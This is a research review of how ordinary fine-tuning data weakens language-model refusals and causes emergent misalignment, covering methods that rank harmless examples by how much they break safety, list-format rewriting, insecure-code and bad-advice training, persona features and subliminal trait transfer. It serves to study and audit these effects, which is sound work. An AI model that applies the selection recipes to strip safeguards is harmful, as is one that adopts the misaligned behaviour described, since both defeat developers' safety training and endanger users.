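This research began with the finding that fine-tuning on whole datasets of ordinary instructions and helpful answers can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on such datasets, sent each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, a widely used set of 52,000 examples, the share of replies rated 5, the most harmful, rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly,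 a similar dataset, raised it from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama 2 and from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training Llama 2 on questions about images raised it from 0% to 18.8%.

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. But the experiment couldn't show whether every example did a little damage or a few did most of it.

### Ranking harmless examples by the damage they do

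In 2024, Luxi He and colleagues tried to select the harmless-looking examples that most weaken refusals. They first used keyword searches to remove harmful content and refusals from the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. They then used Llama-2-7B-Chat to rank the remaining examples by similarity to ten harmful reference examples, all about illegal activities. One ranking used the similarity of hidden states. The other used the similarity of gradients, minus the gradient similarity to refusals of the same ten requests.

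For each ranking, they fine-tuned the model on the top 100 examples, in five runs with different random seeds. They tested it on 520 harmful requests of many kinds, with GPT-3.5 rating the replies from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share of replies rated 5, and it was 0% before fine-tuning. The standard deviation over the five runs is in brackets:

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
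| 100 random examples | 13.0% (8.6) | 8.2% (5.0) |
| Top 100 by hidden states | 71.0% (2.0) | 31.8% (6.0) |
| Top 100 by gradients | 66.5% (5.5) | 53.3% (17.4) |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% (9.2) | 44.8% (8.2) |

On Alpaca, the selected examples did more damage than random ones, by a margin far larger than the variation between runs. On Dolly, the gradient-selected examples also did much more damage than random ones, but their effect varied a lot from run to run.

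For comparison, 100 openly harmful examples gave a rate of 65.8%, slightly less than the harmless ones selected from Alpaca using hidden states. When He and colleagues instead counted replies without typical refusal phrases, the two sets were about level, at 95.3% for the harmful examples and 94.6% for the harmless ones. The difference in the main measure therefore probably reflects GPT-3.5's ratings of how useful the answers were, rather than how often the models refused.

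Two other comparisons in the table change more than one factor at once. Training on the whole dataset took one pass with batches of 128, while training on each selection took five passes with batches of 20. Smaller batches did more damage in a separate test, so comparing the selections with the whole dataset doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Comparing the two rankings doesn't isolate the effect of vector type either, because the hidden-state ranking also had no safe reference set.

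The selected examples also affected models that had played no part in choosing them. These are the results of training other models on the Alpaca examples that Llama-2-7B-Chat had ranked highest:

| Training data | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 34.2% (8.0) | 25.9% (3.4) | 28.8% (8.5) |
| Top 100 by hidden states | 49.3% (5.1) | 57.0% (9.5) | 71.8% (3.6) |
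| Top 100 by gradients | 48.8% (7.5) | 43.3% (11.3) | 61.8% (4.0) |

Hidden-state selection beat random data by 58 points on the original model but by only 15 on Gemma, which He and colleagues trained with a lower learning rate. The rankings therefore seem to depend partly on properties that many models share and partly on properties specific to Llama 2. The examples selected from Dolly using hidden states did twice as much damage to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 (63.1%) as to the smaller model used to select them.

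### Rankings that came out upside down

If a score measures how much an example weakens refusals, the lowest-ranked examples should do the least damage. He and colleagues tested this for gradients with and without the safe reference set:

| Reference sets | Alpaca, top 100 | Alpaca, bottom 100 | Dolly, top 100 | Dolly, bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 46.6% (17.2) | 53.1% (10.5) | 4.9% (1.2) | 47.9% (16.1) |
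| Harmful and safe | 66.5% (5.5) | 3.8% (1.3) | 53.3% (17.4) | 17.5% (12.0) |

When the ranking used only harmful references, the highest- and lowest-ranked Alpaca examples both did heavy damage to the model's safety. In Dolly, the lowest-ranked examples did more damage than the highest-ranked. He et al. suspected confounding factors that similarity to harmful examples doesn't capture. One possible factor is the effect on refusals, which this ranking ignores. The lowest-ranked examples may have reduced the probability of refusals even more than that of harmful answers.

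The two-sided ranking worked much better but still depended on the choice of reference examples. When the ten harmful examples were about hate speech instead of illegal activities, the top 100 from Alpaca gave a rate of 40.2% and the bottom 100 gave 11.1%. On Dolly, even with both reference sets, the bottom 100 did more damage on average than random examples.

The hidden-state ranking failed on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on its top 100 examples gave a rate of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for its bottom 100, so a developer who used it to remove dangerous examples would have removed the safer ones. Ranking the same data with two-sided gradients gave the right order, with 53.4% (4.0) for the top 100 and 19.4% (16.0) for the bottom 100.

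He and colleagues point out that hidden states don't describe how an example will update the model. A simpler reason may also be that the ranking could succeed on Alpaca by telling lists from ordinary prose, but not on GSM8K, where all the answers are worked solutions.

On GSM8K, the model trained on safer data was also nearly as accurate. It solved 19.2% of new problems after training on the bottom 100 examples ranked by gradients, compared with 21.0% for the top 100 and 18.4% before fine-tuning.

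### Lists and arithmetic

He et al. then read the selected examples. The Alpaca examples ranked highest by hidden states were all lists or bullet points, such as tips for saving money. When examples were ranked by gradients with illegal activities as the reference, 45 of the top 100 were requests for a list. With hate speech as the reference, 32 of the top 100 were arithmetic or unit conversions.

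To test whether these formats mattered, they trained the model on 100 random list examples from Alpaca and on 100 random mathematics examples. The attack success rate was 39.4% (7.0) for lists and 56.3% (10.0) for mathematics, compared with 13.0% for random examples of all kinds. Lists and mathematics examples differ from other examples in more than format, so these results don't isolate the effect of format.

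In a second test that controlled for this, He et al. took randomly selected examples and rewrote the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. The rate rose from 13.0% (8.6) to 55.5% (5.4). Since the requests and the content of the answers stayed essentially the same, the format must have caused most of the rise. This test gives stronger evidence than any ranking because it changes only the suspected cause.

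The rewritten lists weakened refusals more than the genuine ones did. One possible reason is that genuine lists mostly follow requests for a list, so the model can learn to number its points when asked. Rewritten lists follow requests of every kind, so the model may learn to begin with "1." whatever the request, including a harmful one. He and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Kim and colleagues found that gradient similarity tracks answer format, which gave reason to doubt that high scores indicate a shared skill. But format is one of the causes of weakened refusals, so a score that responds to format can correctly identify examples that weaken them.

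### Newer rankings and stronger baselines

In 2025, Li, Li and colleagues introduced layer-aware representation filtering (LARF), which uses two-sided hidden-state similarity at the layer that most affects refusals. They trained three newer models on the 1,000 examples it ranked as most damaging and compared it with He and colleagues' gradient method. These are the attack success rates on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests:

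| Model and dataset | Before training | Random | Two-sided gradients | LARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 15.0% | 35.0% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 3.5% | 18.5% | 12.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 6.0% | 11.0% | 24.5% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 9.5% | 39.3% | 75.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 3.5% | 51.0% | 50.5% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 6.0% | 36.0% | 60.5% | 86.5% |

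Selecting examples with hidden states worked better than selecting them with gradients in all six cases, though only slightly in the first. Hidden states therefore probably did poorly in the 2024 experiments partly because of the choice of layer and the lack of safe references. When Li, Li and colleagues removed the safe references from LARF, the examples it ranked lowest also did much more damage. This suggests that ranking examples without safe references is unreliable with hidden states as well as gradients.

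With Llama 3 and Dolly, GradSafe outperformed LARF on two of three benchmarks. GradSafe ignores the training answer and computes a gradient for the prompt followed by "Sure". On HarmBench, its selection gave 82.0%.

LARF may also work partly by detecting long lists. Of the 1,000 Alpaca examples it ranked highest for Llama 3.1, 872 had point-by-point answers, compared with 276 per 1,000 in Alpaca as a whole. The average length was 349 tokens, compared with 138. The comparison did not include a method that chose long lists at random, so it is unclear how much LARF gains from using hidden states.

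Fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples can also weaken refusals substantially. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 random Alpaca examples, and its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 76.2%. When they instead used the 100 examples with the least gradient similarity to harmful data, the rate still reached 52.7%. They conclude that gradients which conflict with safety make the damage worse but aren't necessary for it. However, the ranking they describe compares examples only with harmful data, a method that had already failed in 2024 to place safe examples at the bottom of the ranking. Their test therefore doesn't rule out that a ranking using both harmful and safe references could find safer examples.

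The size of the random effect is more surprising, because Li, Li and colleagues trained the same model on 1,000 random Alpaca examples and measured only 9.0% on the same benchmark, HEx-PHI, though with a different judge. Differences in training probably explain much of the gap. When Guo and colleagues trained low-rank adapters instead of all the parameters, 100 random examples left the rate at 2.4%, although 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%.

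Full fine-tuning on 100 examples also damaged Llama 3.1's general abilities, lowering its score on the MMLU exam questions from 68.6 to 55.0. But this damage can't fully explain the weaker refusals, because Qwen2.5-7B lost less than 5 points on MMLU while the success rate of attacks on it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

### The same content in other languages and in speech

Translating a dataset is another way to keep its content roughly constant. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless English examples with the help of a language model and translated them into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on each version and tested the resulting models on 440 harmful requests.

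The effects differed in direction as well as size. Gemma-3-1B answered 30.2% of the harmful requests in English before fine-tuning, 65.5% after training on the English examples and 76.8% after training on the Hindi ones. Qwen3-0.6B's rate fell from 83.2% to 69.8% with the English examples and 36.5% with the Hindi ones. It also answered fewer harmless requests, so fine-tuning may have damaged the model rather than made it safer.

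Testing only in English can miss weakened refusals in other languages. Training Gemma-3-4B on the English examples barely changed its answers to English requests, but after training on the Portuguese version, it answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. General ability scores did not reliably indicate weakened refusals, since results on a short version of MMLU sometimes rose and sometimes fell as models answered more harmful requests.

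With speech, an example can resemble a harmful request in its words or in its sound. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, ranked harmless spoken questions by their closeness to harmful recordings and trained three models on the closest quarter. These are the attack success rates on one of their two benchmarks:

| Training data | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
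|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| Random quarter | 5.4% | 13.9% | 5.2% |
| Closest in the model's own audio encoder | 58.1% | 14.8% | 30.1% |
| Closest in the meaning of the words | 87.1% | 20.2% | 9.4% |
| Closest in sound | 34.6% | 2.9% | 23.5% |

Closeness in meaning predicted the damage to Kimi-Audio, while closeness in sound was a better predictor for Qwen2.5-Omni. For Audio Flamingo 3, selecting examples with the model's own encoder did hardly better than chance, and selecting them by sound made the model safer. Roh and colleagues attribute these differences to how each model converts audio before passing it to its language model, since some designs discard details of the voice.

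Individual figures are noisy, however. Kimi-Audio's rate was 2.9% after fine-tuning on a random half of the data and 32.7% after fine-tuning on a random three-quarters. The differences were also smaller on the second benchmark, where Kimi-Audio's rate was 26.3% with data selected by meaning and 12.8% with random data.

Roh and colleagues also trained two of the models on written transcripts of the examples selected by meaning. For Audio Flamingo 3, the rate was 20.2% with the recordings and 2.1% with the transcripts. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the transcripts did more damage, with a rate of 16.4% against 9.4% for the recordings. Because the recordings and transcripts contained the same words, the damage must depend on the model and the form in which it receives an example, as well as on the example's content.

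### Why harmless data might weaken refusals

Ranking examples by gradient relies on the assumption that some harmless examples push the parameters in the same direction as harmful ones. He et al. found some support for this. The average cosine with the harmful gradient was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and −0.04 for random examples. But these values are tiny and don't closely match how much each kind of data weakened refusals. Random GSM8K problems did about as much damage as lists (41.0% against 39.4%), and random Alpaca examples also weakened refusals despite a negative cosine. A shared direction is probably part of the explanation, but the effect on refusals has to be measured as well.

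Another explanation is that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, so fine-tuning only has to change those words. A model that begins with "I'm sorry" usually goes on to refuse, and one that begins with "1." usually goes on to answer. The rewriting test fits this explanation well, as does the success of gradients computed from only the first ten tokens. Guo and colleagues made models with weakened refusals start their answers with a refusal phrase. In two versions of Llama 3.1 with extra refusal training, this cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% and from 59.6% to 2.1%. Because 34.9% of attacks on the first version still succeeded, the opening words can't fully determine whether a model refuses.

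The opening words may also explain why lists do more damage than ordinary prose, which doesn't start with a refusal either. A hundred lists push the model towards the same first token, while a hundred random answers push it towards many different ones. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that uniform data are more harmful. They grouped Alpaca and Dolly examples by hidden state and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a single group, without using harmful data to select them. Harmful replies reached 56.3% for Alpaca and 68.7% for Dolly, compared with 40.7% and 52.3% for the 100 examples most similar to harmful data. They suggest that the model overfits to a narrow set of examples. But the Alpaca group consisted of lists, so the test doesn't separate the effect of uniformity from that of format. Testing a uniform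 group in another format, such as translations, would be more informative.

*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) starts from nearly the opposite hypothesis, that outliers in harmless data weaken safety the most. Guo and colleagues found that avoiding outliers helped only a little, with a rate of 66.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples.

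A more general explanation is that fine-tuning trains a model to comply. Ordinary instruction data contain few refusals, and He and colleagues removed those they could find, so nearly every example showed the model complying. Qi and colleagues similarly suggest that training for helpfulness conflicts with refusing. This would explain why random data weaken refusals somewhat, but not why the bottom 100 Alpaca examples left the rate at 3.8%, since those examples comply too.

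Refusals also weaken unevenly across types of harmful request, whereas a general increase in compliance should affect them all. Li, Li and colleagues found large increases in compliance with requests to write something, such as disinformation or phishing messages, but no significant change for physical harm or illegal activities. Qi and colleagues found that refusals were consistently weakest for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. One possible reason is that requests to write something look most like ordinary instructions, but refusal training may also have covered these categories less well.

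Hsiung and colleagues looked for the cause in the refusal training itself. They suspected that refusals are easier to overwrite when the examples that taught them resemble the later data. To test this, they trained their own chat models from Llama 2, using 5,000 safety examples that were either similar to the later data, dissimilar to it or random. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of conversations with summaries. These are the shares of harmful replies afterwards:

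| Model and later data | Similar safety data | Random safety data | Dissimilar safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

Dissimilar safety data always gave the lowest rate, but most of the gaps were small. With only 1,000 safety examples, random data did worse than similar data on Alpaca for both models, which the theory doesn't predict. The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. Using all 7,700 examples lowered the smaller model's rate on Alpaca to 32.3%.

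Under all these explanations, a score could detect the damage before training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that such scores can miss it. The first training steps may not change the parameters that matter for refusals, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then directs later steps towards changing them. A gradient score computed at the start would be near zero for such data. This could help explain why even low-scoring examples sometimes do damage, although nobody has shown that it accounts for the failed rankings.

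Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can weaken refusals, but it doesn't seem to erase what the model learned about refusing. Guo and colleagues restored refusals completely with ten safety examples after training on 100 harmless ones, and with 50 after training on 5,000. When they decoded the hidden states of a model with weakened refusals layer by layer, the signal for refusing still grew towards the output, but the signal for complying grew faster. Copying the original model's final-layer hidden state into the weakened model restored 97% of its preference for refusing, but this is weak evidence because that state almost entirely determines the next word.

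Similarly, a system prompt telling the audio models to refuse harmful requests brought the attack success rate close to zero on the main benchmark, so they could still recognise many such requests. Refusals may be harder to protect during the fine-tuning that weakens them. When Qi and colleagues mixed 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca before training GPT-3.5 Turbo on it, 22.1% of the model's replies still received the worst rating, compared with 31.8% without the safety examples.

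## Emergent misalignment as a test with a known cause

Data selection results are easier to check for emergent misalignment, because researchers know which part of the training data causes it. When researchers ranked harmless-looking examples by how much they weaken refusals, nobody knew the correct ranking beforehand.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow data

Emergent misalignment happens when fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in February 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. The fine-tuned model gave such answers to neutral, open-ended questions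 about 20% of the time and the original GPT-4o never did, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

Training on the same requests with secure code had no such effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that insecure code didn't have this effect either when the user had asked for it as teaching material. The flaws alone therefore don't explain the change. It also matters that the user hasn't asked for them.

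In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same pattern outside code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car repair, with correct and incorrect answers to each. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on the incorrect answers but not after training on the correct ones.

Emergent misalignment is useful for testing attribution scores because every training example has a label, and the bad examples have good counterparts on the same subject. The bad examples also don't resemble the misbehaviour they cause. A search for text resembling a speech about enslaving humanity wouldn't return a Python function with careless file permissions, so a score that finds the function must be detecting something other than shared words or topics. But the labels only establish that the bad examples cause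 the misbehaviour as a group, not how much each one contributes.

### Removing examples and retraining

Kowal and colleagues built four datasets, each half good and half bad. The bad halves contained bigoted or conspiratorial opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each mixture, and a judge model rated the results from 0 to 100 for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy.

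They then scored every training example by four methods: ordinary influence functions, Concept Influence (which replaces the loss on one answer with a trait direction), projection difference and the vector filter. For each method, they removed more and more of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples and retrained.

In Qwen, removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the score for the evil trait on all four datasets, and Concept Influence worked best. The two projection methods beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the bad training answers sound like the malicious answers in the test. On mathematics mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the bad examples, and projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. A wrong sum probably doesn't lie far along the evil direction, even if training on it moves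 the model in that direction.

The other results are more mixed. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. In Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use trait directions, and the simple vector filter often worked well. Training on insecure code didn't misalign Llama, so there was no effect to trace. Overall, trait directions helped fairly consistently, and the extra computation for gradients was most worthwhile when the training data didn't resemble the trait.

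Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make a model considerably more evil than training on the full mixture. With insecure code, the full mixture produced an evil score of about 1, and the selected subset produced a score about ten times higher. Kowal and colleagues conclude that a small fraction of the data can account for most of the effect.

A simpler explanation is that the top of an accurate ranking contains few good examples, which counteract the bad ones. When Wang and colleagues varied the proportions for GPT-4o, insecure code caused mild misalignment when it made up 75% of the data, while bad health advice did so at 25%. A dataset that is half insecure code may therefore contain too little of it to cause misalignment. To show that the selected examples are unusually potent, researchers would have to compare them with the same number of random bad examples.

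### Differences among the bad examples

Paulo and Jaburi, who also worked on Concept Influence, made this comparison with colleagues in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026). They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples, all of them bad career advice, and asked the fine-tuned model 44 questions. They scored the training examples with EK-FAC influence functions, using a query that contrasted the model's misaligned answers with its aligned ones. For each set of examples they removed, they trained 12 models with different random seeds.

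They also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a separate model that classifies harmful text. These are the approximate results of removing 20% of the data:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | 45% |
| Highest influence | 40% |
| Lowest influence | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

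The bad examples differ in their effect, and the differences are larger when a model trains on only a small subset. One selection of 5% gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and another gave only 20%. However, a random 5% of the bad advice also misaligned the model slightly more than the whole dataset did, so a small subset that causes more misalignment than the full dataset isn't in itself evidence that the score used to select it is good.

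The middle of the ranking was informative too. When Paulo and colleagues split the data into tenths by influence and trained a model on each, misalignment mostly rose with the score, from about 20 percentage points below the random baseline to about 20 above it. Neither the length of an example nor the model's loss on it predicted much, so the score was probably not just a proxy for short answers.

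Part of the difference may come from how well the examples teach bad career advice. After training on the 20% with the lowest influence, the model gave bad career advice a little under 80% of the time, down from about 95%.

Another experiment used equal parts good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, while influence functions reached 0.9171. Yet removing the examples with the highest influence left less misalignment than removing those WildGuard rated most harmful. The difference was small, but it suggests that the high-influence examples contributed more to the misalignment, even though WildGuard identified more of the bad advice.

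It is still unclear what makes an example influential. One of the highest-ranked answers advises someone who wants to work in software to learn outdated languages or get a typewriting certificate. One of the lowest-ranked recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for an advanced one. A language model rated how wrong and how overconfident each answer was. These ratings correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by them changed misalignment less than selecting by influence did.

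Wang and colleagues found a different tendency when they compared whole datasets. Training on subtly wrong answers misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than training on blatantly wrong ones. This may be partly because models trained on blatant errors gave more satirical or absurd answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent rather than misaligned.

The rankings also depended on the model. Scores from two runs of the same model with different seeds had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for careers and education. Filtering with another model's scores still helped, but generally less than using the model's own.

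### Misbehaviour that ordinary questions miss

These removal tests depend on the test questions revealing whatever misalignment remains, which may not hold. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. On the standard questions, under 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When they added an instruction to format each answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code training data, the misaligned share rose to 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%.

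A low score after removing some of the bad examples could therefore mean that the misbehaviour has gone, or that it now appears only with a cue from the training data. The second possibility might explain the low evil score that Kowal and colleagues found for the half-and-half code mixture. Researchers could check by asking the test questions again in the format of the removed data.

The control in which users ask for insecure code to use in teaching has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on this control also became misaligned when the test prompts contained similar cues.

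### Matching insecure code to harmful answers

Reddy and colleagues used the original code data to test whether gradients connect the insecure code to the misalignment it causes. They took 6,000 insecure examples, 6,000 matched secure ones, and two models that others had already misaligned by training them on the insecure set, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B.

The reference set contained only the clearly misaligned answers that each model gave to open-ended questions unrelated to code. Each code example's score was the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of these answers. If the scores reflect the cause of the misalignment, insecure examples should score higher than secure ones.

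They repeated the test with the models as they were before the insecure-code training, and with the harmful answers swapped between the two models. These are the AUCs:

| Model that computes the gradients | Harmful answers from the same model family | Harmful answers from the other family |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training on insecure code | 0.431 | 0.502 |
| Mistral, after | 0.865 | 0.832 |
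| Qwen, before | 0.552 | 0.535 |
| Qwen, after | 0.604 | 0.247 |

Before fine-tuning, Mistral ranked the insecure examples slightly below the secure ones. After fine-tuning, it ranked them well above the secure ones, whichever model had written the harmful answers.

The evidence from Qwen is much weaker. With 6,000 examples of each kind, sampling error in the code examples would typically move an AUC by only about 0.005, which is too little to explain why Qwen's 0.604 differs from the chance level of 0.5. But it is also too little to explain the AUCs from before the models were misaligned, 0.552 and 0.431. Some other difference between the two sets of code can evidently shift the AUC by 0.05 or more, and Qwen's rise after fine-tuning was no larger than that.

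The AUC of 0.247 is odder still. When Qwen scored the code against Mistral's harmful answers, the secure example ranked above the insecure one in about three pairs out of four. Someone with labels could reverse the ranking and get an AUC of 0.753, but an auditor without labels wouldn't know to do so. One possible reason for the inversion is that the score has no safe reference set, which also produced inverted rankings in the work on refusals.

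The misaligned models' gradients for the insecure and secure examples might also differ simply because the models had trained on only the insecure ones. Scoring the code against harmless answers from the same models would help separate the two explanations.

This is diagnosis after the fact, because the harmful answers came from models that were already misaligned. A developer deciding whether to train on the data wouldn't have those answers. Even when Reddy and colleagues supplied them to the original models, the scores were close to chance. Kowal and colleagues' influence methods also used answers from the fine-tuned model. Their projection methods needed only the original model, so a developer could run them before training, but those were the methods that failed on mathematics mistakes.

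### What an AUC of 0.604 means for an auditor

Suppose an auditor has all 12,000 code examples without labels and can afford to remove 2,400 of them. If the scores for each kind of code follow a bell curve with the same spread, we can work out roughly what removing the top 2,400 would do:

| | AUC 0.604 | AUC 0.865 |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure examples removed | 1,510 | 2,220 |
| Secure examples removed | 890 | 180 |
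| Insecure examples left | 4,490 | 3,780 |
| Insecure share of the remaining data | 47% | 39% |

Removing a fifth of the data at random would take 1,200 examples of each kind and leave the insecure share at 50%. With an AUC of 0.604, removing the same amount lowers that share by three percentage points. To catch 90% of the insecure examples, the auditor would have to discard about 82% of the secure ones. With an AUC of 0.865, they would still discard about 39%.

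Finding the bad examples gets harder if they are rare. With 100 insecure examples among 10,000, the auditor's 100 highest-scoring examples would include two or three of them at an AUC of 0.604 and about 20 at 0.865. Random choice would find one. An auditor can use a score of this quality to judge whether a dataset as a whole may deserve a closer look, but not to decide which examples to delete.

These figures count examples by label and don't measure how much each one affects the model. If the highest-scoring insecure examples were also the most damaging, removing 1,510 of them might help more than the count suggests. We don't know, because Reddy and colleagues didn't retrain in this experiment.

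### From persona features to web documents

A model can hardly learn about Nazis from fine-tuning on flawed code, so its misbehaviour must draw on something it learned elsewhere. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious characters because doing so makes such answers more probable.

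Their evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many directions, or features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to trace such features back to pretraining text. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which 17% to 35% of the models' answers were misaligned. They then looked for features that were more active in these models than in models trained on good advice. They added each of 126 candidate features to the hidden states of an aligned model, and 25 of them produced coherent but misaligned answers.

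For 23 of the features, a million web documents were ranked by how strongly each document activated the feature. The top documents were often about villains, domination or abuse. Some features instead responded to a tone, such as sarcasm, across many different subjects.

This search uses hidden states, so it finds documents by resemblance. To test whether these documents affect behaviour, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on them. Training on a feature's top 1,000 documents strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases, but it didn't produce emergent misalignment, even after they tidied the text and added a suitable user prompt to each document. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, from a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

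They then had a language model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. After training on 1,000 of these pairs, up to 10.8% of answers were misaligned, with much less incoherence. Pairs based on random documents had a weaker effect. For Gemma 3 27B, the rate was 4.0% with random documents and 10.4% with the selected ones. Both content and form therefore matter, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the machine-written style.

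Although the original documents failed, they could still be a source of the features. A story about a villain could help a model form a malicious character during pretraining and still have little effect when a finished chat model trains on it. But the ranking doesn't establish that the documents are a source. The pretraining data of the four models isn't public, so Vetter and colleagues searched a substitute corpus, and they describe their attribution as correlational. A direct test would add or remove such documents during pretraining, but they didn't have the resources to run one.

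## Traits spread thinly over many examples

Insecure code contains a flaw that an expert could find. Other datasets change a model's behaviour even though no single example looks unusual, because the examples share a slight tendency.

### Numbers that pass on a love of owls

The best-known case comes from *Subliminal Learning*, in which Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted of numbers in a strict format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on those answers, without the instruction about owls. The student named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than it had before this training. The same happened with other animals and with trees.

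Cloud and colleagues compared the student with the original model and with a control student trained on numbers written without the instruction. The student had a stronger preference than either, so training on lists of numbers alone doesn't explain it. Misalignment spread in the same way. In one test, a teacher misaligned by training on insecure code wrote solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless, but the student trained on them still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

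The effect can be large. When Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the number experiment with Qwen2.5-7B for *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, one student named its teacher's favourite animal, the cat, in 87% of its answers. Yet Cloud and colleagues read many examples and found no sign of the traits. The language models they used as classifiers couldn't reliably detect the traits either, even with labelled examples in the prompt.

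### What the student has to share with its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that some transfer is unavoidable when the teacher and student models start from the same parameters. A single, sufficiently small gradient step on text generated by the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the text is about.

A model with two parameters shows why. Suppose that learning to love owls raised both of the teacher's parameters by 1, and that the numbers it generates have sensitivities of 0.2 and −0.1 to those parameters. The numbers then shift by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. A student trained to reproduce this shift changes each parameter in proportion to the shift times the sensitivity, which gives 0.02 and −0.01. The dot product of the student's change with the teacher's is 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, which can't be negative because it is the square of the shift in the numbers.

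The student's second parameter still moved away from the teacher's, so a preference that depended mostly on that parameter would have weakened. The theorem allows this because it concerns only the overall direction of the student's movement. It also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, where the teacher had the same parameters as the student and differed only in its instructions.

In the first experiments, a shared starting point looked essential. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher had no effect on a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) corrected this picture in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small models with known training histories and counted how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any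 control student did. These are their results for Pythia models, with a last row for pairs that combine Pythia and OLMo:

| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
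| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither, and different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

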